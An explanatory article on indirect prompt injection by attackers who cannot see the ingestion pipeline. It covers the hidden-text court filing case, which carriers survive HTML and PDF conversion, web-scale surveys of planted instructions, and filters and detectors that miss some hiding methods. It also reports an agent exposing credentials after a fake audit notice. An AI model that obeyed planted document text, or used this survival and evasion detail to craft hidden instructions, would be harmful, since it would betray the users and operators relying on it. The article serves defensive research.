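# How document parsing, chunking and summarization affect planted instructions when the attacker cannot see the pipeline

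## What is a blind content attacker, and what happens to a page before a model reads it?

Indirect prompt injection means placing text in a web page, PDF, email or other document so that an AI system reading the document will treat that text as a command. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and generate more of it. People use them to digest files, search document collections and carry out tasks on the web. Before a document reaches the model, software called the ingestion pipeline turns the file into text and may also cut the text, select from it or condense it. Someone who plants an instruction in a document often doesn't know what the pipeline does, or whether an AI system will read the document.

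### A court filing for an unknown reader

Matthew Elliott was in that position in July 2026. He was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court without a lawyer, and the chief clerk had denied his request for a default, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded as the rules require. On July 24 he filed a new motion containing white 3-point text on a white background, Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* for the news site 404 Media. According to the court's findings, which the lawyer Michael Berman quotes in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), the hidden text was an instruction to any AI model reviewing the document to produce output that agreed with the filing and to treat the clerk's ruling as a mistake in need of correction. The text appeared under the caption and again at the end. A second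 filing that day contained a shorter version, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, an alert by Brendan Palfreyman, the lawyer who spotted the case.

Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space in two of the filings while working through the docket on paper. No software had caught the hidden text. Spader issued a warning about concealed text on July 31 and set a hearing for August 4. Elliott kept hiding text in his filings, though now only jokes and a link to a video. At the hearing he said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Spader did not believe him, and on August 6 he took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper, which has no hidden text layer.

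The planted instruction influenced no ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. It does use AI for other work. Spader had Google's Gemini translate a Brazilian decision for this case and checked his authorities with Westlaw's AI features. The judge considered the attempt itself wrong and took it to be aimed at "whatever artificial-intelligence tool ANY reader of the filing might use", which includes tools used by opposing lawyers. Palfreyman writes that opposing lawyers now routinely run incoming documents through AI, and Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises litigators to inspect filings and discovery materials for invisible text.

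Palfreyman believes this was the first time a US court caught such an attempt, but the idea was not new. A year earlier, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that an AI assistant reads the full text layer of a brief, including text people can't see, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). A Brazilian labor court had also fined lawyers for such an attempt.

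### Why a model can take a document for a command

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the command into the chatbot. Elliott's was indirect, because the command sat in a document that someone else might later give to a model. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to how developers build applications on language models. The application combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the document into one long text. The model reads this text as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing reliably separates the instructions from the document.

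Developers mark where each part of the sequence begins, and AI companies train models to prioritize what the developer and the user want. But the marks are themselves part of the sequence, and a learned priority can fail. Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that a command typed into a customer's name is stored as text and never run. The language models in common use have no second channel. A blanket rule against following instructions in documents would not work either, because users often want the model to follow them. For example, a user might ask an agent (a system that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line) to install a program by following the steps on a web page.

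### What the attacker knows

A blind content attacker controls only the content. They choose the wording of the planted instruction and its carrier, which is the part of the page or file that holds it, such as body text, a comment or metadata. They do not know which converter will turn the file into text, whether a filter will clean it, how large the pieces will be if software splits it, where a length limit will fall, whether another model will summarize it first, or which model will read the result. They also get no feedback, so they cannot learn from failed attempts.

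Let *d* be the document, *p* the planted instruction and *T* the whole pipeline. The attacker chooses *p* and its place in *d*, and the model receives *T*(*d* + *p*). The attacker does not know *T* and never sees its output.

Researchers seldom study exactly this kind of attacker. *TopicAttack* (2025), which presents an injection technique, comes close. Its attackers can change only external content and know nothing about the deployed model, the system prompt or the defenses. Even so, one of its examples asks for guest access to a particular brand of smart lock, which makes sense only if the attacker guesses that the agent controls one. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) allows a single attempt without feedback, but its attacker sees the user's request and the agent's public role beforehand and may have studied the outcomes of earlier attacks. It also attaches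 the planted text directly to something the agent observes, so *T*, in the notation above, leaves the text unchanged.

An attacker with an account on the target system has an even greater advantage, because they can submit a document, read the answer and revise the document. After enough rounds, they may infer a good deal about *T* without seeing its code.

Blind planting happens at scale. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, which is consistent with people copying a stock phrase and leaving it for any system that might read the page. The method somewhat overstates their similarity because a search for known phrases finds only instructions that resemble them. "Attacker" is an imprecise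 term for many of the people who planted these instructions. In the sample from the general web crawl, site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions themselves, and the aims across the whole collection included protecting content from AI systems and detecting bots.

### From file to prompt

Suppose the defendant's lawyers had kept the Elliott case file in a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which searches a document collection and gives the model the best-matching pieces. Elliott's motion might then have gone through nine steps.

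The software first fetches the file. 404 Media downloaded the filings from the court's website. If the file is a web page, the server also sends HTTP headers ahead of it, which are technical lines that visitors do not see. Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 planted instructions in headers alone.

A converter then turns the file into text. A PDF normally records characters together with their position, font and color, and a converter that reads this layer usually keeps the characters and discards the color. White 3-point type comes out looking like the rest of the motion. This is flattening, the loss of the signs that show where text came from and whether anyone could see it. Optical character recognition would probably miss the hidden text, because it works from an image of the page, where white letters do not show against a white background, although Harris Beach Murtha's alert states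 that it would pick up the text just as a parser does. Two converters can therefore produce different texts from the same PDF or web page. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of planted instructions, includes a pair of cases in which the attacker puts an instruction either in the visible body of a page or in an HTML comment, a note in the page's code that browsers do not display. Some converters keep such comments and others discard them.

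Next a filter may remove menus, text a person could not see, or passages that look like commands to an AI. If the filter runs after the converter has discarded the color, it cannot use color to tell Elliott's hidden lines from his argument.

The system then cuts the text into chunks, often of a few hundred words, and may let neighboring chunks overlap so that a sentence at the border appears whole in at least one. In a reasonably long motion, Elliott's two copies would be in different chunks. The court thought he had repeated the text to get it into a model more than once.

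Indexing stores each chunk, commonly with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can find the chunks closest to a question, which may be asked months later. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that an attacker can place a document in the collection well in advance, for instance as a product review or a support ticket, and that this single document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

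When a lawyer asks a question, the system retrieves the chunks closest to it. A second model, called a reranker, may then reorder them and pass on only the best few. A question about the motion for default would probably bring up the chunk under the caption. A question about Elliott's privacy claims might bring up neither copy, and then the instruction has no effect, however well he worded it.

If the selected text is still too long, the software truncates it, usually at the end. Some systems also have a model write an intermediate summary, which the main model receives instead of the source. The summarizing model reads the planted instruction too, and may omit it, mention it as an oddity of the filing, or obey it. Finally, the software assembles the prompt from the system prompt, the lawyer's question and whatever remains of the motion.

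Few systems run all nine steps, and the order varies. A browsing assistant that opens a page for a user fetches it, converts it, perhaps filters, truncates or summarizes it, and assembles the prompt, all within seconds. It usually needs no index, so an instruction on that page does not have to rank highly in a search. A RAG system typically runs the steps up to and including indexing when it builds its collection, and the rest each time someone asks a question. To be retrieved, an instruction in the collection has to resemble what users ask about, or share a chunk with text that does.

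Any of these steps can do one of four things to a planted instruction:

- drop it, as when a converter discards the comment that held it;
- break it, as when a chunk boundary leaves the verb in one piece and its object in another;
- reword it, as when a summarizer turns a command into a remark that the document contains a command;
- pass it on.

A reworded instruction may still work if it is still a command with the same meaning. A step that keeps the words can also change a great deal around them. For example, flattening would have kept every word of Elliott's hidden text but removed the one feature that gave it away.

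### Survival and obedience

A planted instruction survives if it reaches the main model with its meaning intact. Whether the model then carries it out is a separate matter, obedience. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, depends on both. Leaving aside cases in which a summarizer obeys the instruction before the main model sees anything, the two multiply:

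attack success rate = P(survival) × P(obedience, given survival)

In an invented example, a pipeline lets through 20 of 100 planted instructions and the model obeys 5 of those 20, so the attack success rate is 5%. A tester who skipped the pipeline and pasted the instructions straight into the prompt would have measured about 25% if the model treats both kinds of input alike, which it may not. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly treats delivery as a component outside the planted text, one that testers can vary while holding the rest fixed.

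Several tests from 2026 measure only whether an agent obeys a planted instruction once it has been exposed to it. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents performing tasks and replayed each one from the point where outside text came in, inserting an instruction written by Shade, its automated attacker. Each of those points had to accept text of any length, so the test provides little evidence about length limits. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) likewise measures compliance only by what an agent does after exposure to the instruction. Its measure also counts partial successes, such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. The official check in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, would record that transfer as a failure.

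It is easy to find cases where a planted instruction reaches a model but the model does not obey it. In one run from the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), an agent read a file, noted in its written reasoning that the planted instruction was an injection, and continued its documentation work. Such explicit refusals were rare. In another run, GPT-4o-mini was supposed to fix insecure cryptography in a Python project but exposed credentials instead, after a fake audit notice appeared in the output of its first command.

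Elliott's idea of an audit conflates the two. He told Koebler that his instruction could have had only two outcomes: either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI system encountered it and the audit produced a result. In fact, a person found it on paper. A court's AI system could also have processed the motion without giving any sign of it, because the converter worked from an image of the page, the question retrieved other chunks, or the model received the instruction and ignored it. To Elliott, each of these would have looked the same as a court that used no AI.

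## Which parts of a web page survive conversion to text?

A web page has more places to plant instructions than Elliott's PDF. Besides the visible text, its author can put them in text hidden by the page's styling, code comments, image descriptions, data for search engines, and HTTP headers. A model may receive all of these or only some, depending on how the software that reads the page for it works.

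### A page with seven fruits

Suppose a library puts up a small page with a white background, and someone writes the name of a fruit in each place where a visitor would not normally look. The server sends this:

```
X-Note: apple

<html>
<head>
<title>Library hours</title>
<meta name="description" content="banana">
<script type="application/ld+json">{"description": "cherry"}</script>
</head>
<body>
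<!-- damson -->
<p>Open from nine to five.</p>
<p style="display:none">elderberry</p>
<p style="color:white">fig</p>
<img src="door.jpg" alt="grape">
</body>
</html>
```

The first line is an HTTP header. The rest is HTML, the page's code, in which tags such as `<p>` (paragraph) mark the role of each piece of text. The title appears in the browser's tab. The meta description is a summary for search engines and link previews. The script holds structured data for search engines in a format called JSON-LD. Damson is in a comment. The style "display:none" keeps elderberry off the screen, and fig is white text on a white background. Grape is in the alt text, which describes an image for people who cannot see it. A visitor sees the opening hours and a photo of a door, but none of the fruit names.

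### Reading the code without drawing the page

The simplest method is to give the model the raw response, with the headers and code exactly as the server sent them. All seven fruits survive. If the software passes on only the HTML source, only apple is lost, because it was in the headers. The code of a typical page takes up far more room than its words, so developers often extract the text first.

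A text extractor begins by parsing the source into a tree. Beautiful Soup, a widely used Python package, represents tags, ordinary strings and comments as different types of object. Its get_text function joins the strings in the tree. By default it includes only ordinary strings and a rare XML type, according to Launchpad's *Some tags never contain 'text' per the HTML spec*, a bug report about the package. It therefore omits comments, though a programmer can tell it to include other types. It also omits banana and grape because they are attributes, which Beautiful Soup stores as properties of a tag and not as strings. For the library page, get_text normally returns the title, the opening hours, elderberry and fig.

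Whether Beautiful Soup keeps cherry, the word in the structured data, depends on the HTML parser. Since version 4.9.0, the library has generally left the contents of scripts, stylesheets and templates out of the text when it uses lxml or Python's built-in parser. With its third parser, html5lib, cherry comes through along with the braces around it. If the programmer does not choose a parser, Beautiful Soup looks for lxml first, then html5lib, and then the built-in parser. The same program could therefore drop an instruction in structured data on one computer and pass it to the model on another that has html5lib but not lxml, and even the operator may not know this.

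Browsers have a similar but less selective function called textContent. It returns the content of every element, including scripts and stylesheets, according to *Node*, an entry in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers.

Some extractors try to keep only the main article, typically by looking for a block with a lot of running text and few links and discarding menus, sidebars and footers. They may therefore keep a hidden instruction inside the article but drop a visible one in the footer. Trafilatura, a popular Python extractor, has settings that add images and metadata, such as the title and description, to its output. Mozilla's Readability, the code behind Firefox's reader view, skips an element whose own style attribute contains display:none, so it would drop elderberry, but it does not check for white text. Converters that produce Markdown, a simple text format, often keep alt text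 because Markdown's image syntax includes it.

These results follow from how HTML separates text from appearance. Damson is marked as a comment in the source, so any parser can tell that it is not page text. Elderberry and fig are marked as paragraphs, just like the opening hours, and differ only in their styling, which a text extractor does not apply. On a real page it often couldn't, because the styling rules are usually in a separate stylesheet that the extractor never downloads. To determine what a visitor can see, the software would have to work out which rules apply to each element, where the element ends up on the screen and what covers it, which would require most of a browser's rendering code.

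So an extractor of this type discards comments and headers, which are invisible by nature, but keeps paragraphs hidden by styling. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) found that extraction removed a comment and some alt text from a test page but kept the text hidden by styling. Nothing in the extracted text distinguishes the hidden "fig" from the page's opening hours.

### Reading the page as a browser displays it

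Other systems open the page in a real browser, often one without a window, and read the result. They often use innerText, which returns roughly what a user would get by selecting part of the page and copying it, according to MDN's *HTMLElement*. Elderberry disappears because a user can't select it, but Fig stays because white text can still be copied.

"As displayed" is therefore a looser standard than "visible to a person". Cobalt's *getter tests* check how a browser engine handles innerText. In one test, innerText must return text with an opacity of zero, which is completely transparent. In others, it must leave out text that a visitor does see, such as text in an input box or text added by a stylesheet.

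MDN notes that innerText returns the same thing as textContent if the element is not being rendered. So if a program loads a page's code into memory without rendering it, innerText will keep hidden text that a developer may expect it to remove. The result would include elderberry, and also cherry if the program reads the whole page.

Browsers also build an accessibility tree, an outline of the page for screen readers and similar aids. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, can write such an outline as text, and browsing agents often work from it because it lists the buttons and links they can use. The outline omits elderberry because display:none also hides an element from screen readers. It includes fig because color makes no difference to a screen reader, and grape because alt text is meant for screen readers. Many ordinary pages also contain text meant only for screen readers, so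 the outline regularly includes words that sighted visitors never see.

A screenshot contains only what appears in the captured area, and none of the fruits do. Alt text would show up only if the photo failed to load. A screenshot does include any writing inside the photo, which none of the text-based methods would pick up. Hidden text in a very faint shade may also survive, since software can sometimes detect a contrast that people miss.

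Many pages use JavaScript to load or change their text after they open. A converter that reads the source uses the file the server sent, while a browser shows the page after the scripts have run. An instruction added by a script may therefore reach only systems that use a browser. A script can also delete an instruction before the system extracts the browser's text.

The table shows what happens to each carrier under default settings, on a page that has loaded normally. "Depends" means the result varies with the settings, the parser or the position of the text on the page.

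| Carrier | Raw response | HTML source | Text from source | Text as displayed | Article extraction | Accessibility snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible body text | kept | kept | kept | kept | depends | kept | depends |
| Text with display:none (elderberry) | kept | kept | kept | dropped | depends | dropped | dropped |
| White text on white (fig) | kept | kept | kept | kept | depends | kept | dropped |
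| HTML comment (damson) | kept | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Alt text (grape) | kept | kept | dropped | dropped | depends | kept | dropped |
| Page title | kept | kept | kept | dropped | depends | depends | depends |
| Meta description (banana) | kept | kept | dropped | dropped | depends | dropped | dropped |
| Structured data (cherry) | kept | kept | depends | dropped | depends | dropped | dropped |
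| HTTP header (apple) | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |

Only visible text has a good chance of surviving every conversion method. White text is next, since only screenshots and, in some cases, article extraction remove it, and headers are the least likely to survive.

### Where people put planted instructions

People who plant instructions on the web mostly don't use the carriers that best survive conversion to text. The best evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and their headers. They ran similar searches on the two scanning services, Censys and Shodan.

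This gave 31,206 matches, but many came from tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. Google's own search of Common Crawl also returned an overwhelming number of false matches, many from research papers and educational blog posts. Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches with the same wording and position, and two reviewers then judged whether the text was addressed to an AI system or only discussed such text. The team accepted all matches in headers automatically, reasoning that such phrases have no place in a standard header. This left the 15,387 confirmed instructions, including fewer than half of the Common Crawl matches.

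| Carrier | Planted instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| HTML elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Metadata and page titles | 221 | 1% |

Combined with the first table, these counts give a rough estimate of how many instructions would survive. An extractor that takes ordinary text from the source and leaves out scripts would pass on the instructions in HTML elements and the eight in page titles, which make up 4,616, or 30% of the total. The true figure is somewhat lower because some of the instructions listed under HTML elements were in attributes such as alt text. Extracting text this way would therefore remove at least 70% of the planted instructions, although it isn't designed as a defense.

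The estimate applies only to this collection, and the two scanning services skew it. Three quarters of the instructions from those services were in headers, compared with 45% (5,408 of 12,075) in Common Crawl alone. The result also depends on which system reads the page. Many of the instructions in metadata were in tags that social networks and messaging apps use to build link previews, so a system that reads previews might receive them even though a text extractor would not.

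Khodayari and colleagues also checked whether people could see the instructions. They counted all 10,779 instructions in headers, comments, structured data and metadata as invisible. For the 4,608 in HTML elements, they opened the pages in Chrome in January 2026, waited 30 seconds for scripts to run, looked for the text and tested whether anything hid it. They found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible. Another 1,583 were gone, for example because a job listing had closed, and they could not reach the pages for the remaining 86.

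From this, they found that about 87% of the 15,387 instructions were not visible. That total includes instructions that had disappeared before the check. Among the instructions whose visibility they could establish, about 98% were hidden.

Some of their tests could count readable text as hidden. They counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Medium gray text on white can fall just short of that, and most people can still read it. They also counted 1,802 instructions as lying outside the visible part of the window. If that includes text further down the page, a visitor might reach some of it by scrolling. But most cases probably don't depend on these details, because page authors often combined several hiding methods. The most common combination was tiny text, poor contrast and another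 element covering the text.

Switching from a page's source text to the displayed text that a browser returns through innerText would remove only roughly a tenth of the 2,703 hidden instructions. innerText omits text hidden by display:none or a similar setting that removes an element from view, but only 281 instructions used such a setting. It does not omit text because of its color or size. Color and contrast helped to hide 2,397 of the instructions, and 1,358 used text about a pixel high or smaller. A screenshot would omit nearly all of the hidden instructions.

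Planted instructions also tend to stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old archived copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages, and 66% of these copies already contained an instruction. Within a year, an operator may replace the converter several times, so an instruction in structured data that one version drops may get through the next without any change to the page.

Besides unfamiliar wording, the crawl may have missed instructions in other languages, and it did not search images or pages that require a login. The researchers regard the total as a lower bound for instructions written as explicit text. The rarer and more harmful attempts may look different from the stock phrases that make up most of the collection. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant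 to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### Why two counts of headers differ

A second survey, by Andrews (2026) for the security company Signals Corps, looked only at headers and found a much smaller number. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* examined 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. It found headers written for AI systems on 7,959 sites, but only 30 of these sites sent injection attempts, and the attempts from 22 of them were pranks.

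Most of the other sites, 6,989 of them, sent a header that points to an llms.txt file, in which a site describes itself to AI systems. Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. Andrews points out that a server that can tell agents from people has already taken the step needed to show them different content. A crawler might then never receive the instruction that an AI agent gets, whatever converter either of them uses.

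The gap between 7,887 and 30 comes mainly from what each survey counted. Khodayari and colleagues counted instructions, so a site that sends the same header with a thousand pages can add a thousand to the total. Andrews counted each site once. The larger number also includes 2,479 header instructions from the scanning services Censys and Shodan, which the Signals Corps scan did not use. One header, X-LLM, appeared on 1,017 hosts (individual server names, such as www.example.org). The Common Crawl part of the study confirmed instructions on only 285 hosts, so most of the X-LLM hosts must have come from Censys or Shodan.

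Counting hosts brings the two surveys' results much closer together. In the Common Crawl sample, all the instructions placed by site operators, in headers or elsewhere, came from 179 hosts, so at most 179 hosts sent one in a header. The Signals Corps scan, which covered less than a fifth as many pages, found 30 sites that did. The comparison is rough, because a site can have several hosts and the number of sites found does not rise in proportion to the number of pages. The crawls were also eleven months apart, and the studies used different criteria. Khodayari's group accepted any header that contained one of its phrases, while Andrews sorted headers written for AI by purpose. Still, both studies found that such headers are rare on the public web and that most use the name X-AI, which carried 83% of the header instructions in the first study and was used by 24 of the 30 sites in the second.

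Most text converters never receive HTTP headers, because the fetching software passes on only the page itself, but some systems read the whole response. Andrews tested Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that an everyday task such as checking whether a site was up was enough to expose the model to the test headers. An agent with a command line can therefore receive an instruction that a chatbot reading the same page would not, because the agent used a different tool to fetch it.

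A header that only points to another file can also matter. If an agent follows one to an llms.txt file, it fetches plain text, which has no comments or attributes for a converter to drop. Few people seem to have used this route so far. Signals Corps also read the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites, and its blog lists injection attempts at two of them.

Using a header requires control of the server or its settings. Someone who posts a job listing or a forum comment on another company's site normally lacks that control, and often cannot add metadata or structured data either. That leaves the body text, which is one of the carriers most likely to reach a model because most converters keep it. In the Common Crawl sample, Khodayari and colleagues traced 9,731 instructions to site operators, 2,124 to outside contributors such as people posting jobs, and 220 to comments and similar posts by users.

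## Can a filter remove text that people cannot see?

Most converters keep body text even if visitors cannot see it, so an operator needs a filter to keep hidden instructions from a model. Some filters inspect the page's code, some check the styles a browser computes for each element, and the most thorough render the page and check which words appear.

### Visibility depends on the whole page

On the library page, "fig" was white text on a white background. If the library switched to a dark green background, visitors could read the word, although neither the word nor its tag had changed. Whether people can see text also depends on the size of the window and on what else the page draws in the same place. In a PDF, it depends on where the page ends and which layers the viewer shows. It also depends on which program opens the file. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), a paper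 on Office documents, notes that programs can place floating text boxes differently. Prism, the defense proposed in the paper, therefore draws such documents with several programs and compares the results.

Extracted text contains none of this information, so a filter that runs after the converter can judge only the wording. Murray (2025) gives the *PhantomLint* paper itself as an example. It quotes many planted instructions in plain view, so a filter that judged only the wording would flag it.

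### Checking the code or the styles

The fastest filters need no browser and apply fixed rules to the file, such as deleting any element whose code contains display:none. On the library page, this rule would remove "elderberry", but it would miss the word if the styling were in a separate stylesheet. A rule against white text would remove "fig", but it would also remove every white heading on a dark banner.

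PDF filters have similar gaps. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested OpenDataLoader, a converter with built-in filters against hidden instructions. The filters stopped three of eleven ways to hide text: almost-zero font size, text squashed to zero height, and switched-off layers. White text, transparent text, text beyond the edge of the page and text under another object all got through. The chatbot Kimi K2.6 removed most standalone hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters inside a visible line.

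Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in a PDF. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file, while drawing the pages and running optical character recognition (OCR) on them takes more than 20. The scanner reported hidden text in 0.48% of 5,000 PDFs from the web and 0.11% of 4,722 academic papers. It recognized all of the constructions in their benchmark, but its rules were written for those constructions, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle others.

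A browser can solve the stylesheet problem because it works out which styling rules apply to each element, and a program can read the result, called the computed style. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a browser extension that blocks a page if it finds text with an opacity below 0.1 or a font size near zero. The check takes about 0.06 milliseconds. In a test of 1,000 samples, 240 of which had text hidden by styling, the filter stopped 89 attacks, so it caught at most 37% of the hidden ones. One likely reason is that some samples put the text behind other layers of the page, which the published procedure does not check for. The procedure also does not measure the contrast between text and background.

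These omissions would matter on the real web. Of the hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in HTML elements, about half used tiny type and only 20 used opacity, so a filter that tested only those two properties would catch about half at best. Testing contrast too would help a great deal, but the filter would then have to find the background, which may be a photograph or belong to an element several levels up. In 1,860 cases, some of which overlap with those above, another element covered the text. Khodayari's team detected these by querying the browser for the element at that point on the screen.

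Browsers also have a built-in visibility test, but it is narrow. According to pub.dev's *checkVisibility method*, a reference page for programmers, the test checks whether an element has a place in the layout and can optionally check for zero opacity. The page lists no test for color, font size or overlap.

### Comparing the text with a picture of the page

Murray's tool PhantomLint looks for hidden instructions without needing a list of hiding methods. It divides a PDF or web page into blocks and searches for passages similar in meaning to ten phrases typical of planted instructions. For each match, it renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block and runs OCR on the image. If the suspicious words are in the file but not in the OCR output, PhantomLint reports them as hidden. The area has to be small because the same words might be visible elsewhere on the page. The tool also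 blurs low-contrast areas, since OCR can read off-white letters on white that people would miss.

Murray made 26 test documents that used nine classes of hiding, including matching colors, covered text and fonts with blank letters. PhantomLint found the instruction in all of them. It also found at least part of the instruction in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions that Murray had collected, mostly CVs and research preprints, and it correctly did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. To measure false alarms, Murray ran it on the 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. It wrongly flagged three (0.092%), all because of OCR errors, for example on non-English letters or very small type.

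The perfect detection rate applies to familiar wording, because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for stock phrases, some of which are also on PhantomLint's list. If an instruction does not resemble anything on the list, the tool never draws that part of the page. An operator could drop the list and compare every block, but then any OCR error could look like hidden text. The conference organizers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none in the copies Murray downloaded. The authors may have removed them by then, or the tool may have overlooked them.

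PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. That may be acceptable when a system indexes a collection once, but not when an assistant opens pages while the user waits.

An operator can also skip the comparison and give the model only what OCR or a vision model reads from an image of the page. This keeps hidden text from reaching the model, as long as the system always works this way. Liu and Ming found that Gemini 3's web chat resisted all 25 of their PDF constructions in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of the 25 succeeded at 120 pages. The service had apparently switched to extracting text, possibly to save money, and gave the user no sign of the change.

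### Training a detector on the file

A detector might instead learn from examples to recognize PDFs with hidden instructions. *CrackedPDFs*, a July 2026 benchmark by Thienpreecha and Subramanian at Berkeley, contains 29,322 one-page PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. A third of the files have a hidden instruction. The rest are clean or serve as harmless counterparts to the injected ones. The paper's main detector combines the extracted text with features of the file's structure, such as how much text lies off the page or uses an invisible drawing mode.

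On 2,919 PDFs that it had not seen in training, the detector missed 2 of 973 hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. Its F1 score was 0.960, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines recall, the share of injected files that the detector flags, with precision, the share of flagged files that are injected. PromptGuard, a guard model from Meta that received only the extracted text, missed about three quarters of the instructions (recall 0.252). Two detectors trained on structure alone had F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651.

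Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that flattening discards evidence that a guard needs. Their results fit this argument but don't settle it, because they trained their own detector on PDFs from the same generator and used PromptGuard without retraining it. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in the extracted text achieved a perfect score because the generator wrapped each instruction in fixed markers, which the classifier learned to recognize. The researchers therefore discounted its score and removed the markers from the text that their main detector used. They don't report results for a detector trained on this cleaned text alone, which would show how much the structure contributes.

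They also warn readers not to expect similar results on real PDFs or with attackers who adapt. The detector still recognized several hiding methods that they had left out of its training data, but it failed on acrostics, in which the first letters spell out the message. On those, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

False alarms could also be a problem. Suppose a company has 10,000 PDFs, ten of which contain planted instructions. If the detector wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files, as it did in the test, someone would have to review about 400 harmless files to find those ten.

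### Invisible and look-alike characters

Some characters have no visible shape, and some letters look identical to letters of another alphabet. Both survive in plain text, so software can still handle them after the converter has discarded the layout. The usual tool is Unicode normalization. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often allows more than one way to encode the same text, and normalization converts the text to one of them.

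The Unicode normalization form NFC merges equivalent encodings, such as "é" as a single character and "e" followed by an accent. NFKC also replaces stylistic variants with ordinary characters. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization* notes that most characters stay the same under either form. The unchanged characters include several that an operator might expect normalization to remove.

| Character | NFC | NFKC |
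|---|---|---|
| Full-width or decorative letter | unchanged | becomes an ordinary letter |
| Superscript or subscript digit | unchanged | becomes an ordinary digit |
| Zero-width space (an invisible line-break hint) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Soft hyphen (usually invisible) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cyrillic "а" in place of Latin "a" | unchanged | unchanged |

Cyrillic "а" looks like Latin "a", but Unicode treats them as different letters. *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating transcriptions, explains that normalization cannot turn such look-alikes into the same character. Cleaning software therefore needs one step to delete invisible characters and another to replace look-alikes using a table. According to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, Unicode publishes a table with 6,565 entries, but it covers only single characters and so cannot catch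 "rn" used in place of "m".

These steps can work well together. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, combined them with NFKC and a table of 47 pairs. The cleaning exactly restored 97% of documents with added zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original text.

Normalizing, deleting or replacing characters can change the meaning of legitimate text. The Unicode normalization form NFKC, for instance, turns "x²" into "x2". The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC more suitable for identifiers such as user names. Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Thai and Khmer do not put spaces between words, and zero-width spaces can show where a line may break, as *Institutional Books* (2026) explains. Its own pipeline deletes them, though, because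 scanning software inserts them inconsistently. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) removes every character that Unicode classes as a format character, including the joiners that Persian spelling and some emoji require. A table that replaces Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would damage any page in Russian.

If someone scatters invisible characters through a planted instruction, a filter that deletes those characters leaves the instruction in place and restores its ordinary wording. A later filter can then recognize the instruction more easily, but the model may also follow it more easily.

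### How much cleaning reduced attack success

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, January 2026), a benchmark, tested both kinds of cleaning in a complete RAG system. Guo and Wei assembled 6,200 pages in the style of social media and planted instructions in five kinds of carrier, including ARIA labels, which describe parts of a page to screen readers. Their pipeline parses each page, cuts it into overlapping chunks, indexes them, retrieves the five that best match a question and passes them to a model. They prompt the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

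The researchers could turn each defense on or off. Sanitization removes or neutralizes hidden elements, off-screen elements and risky attributes, but keeps visible text. Normalization applies NFKC and strips control characters. The table shows attack success rates. Its last column adds a third defense, which requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer.

| Carrier | No defense | Sanitization | Normalization | All three defenses |
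|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
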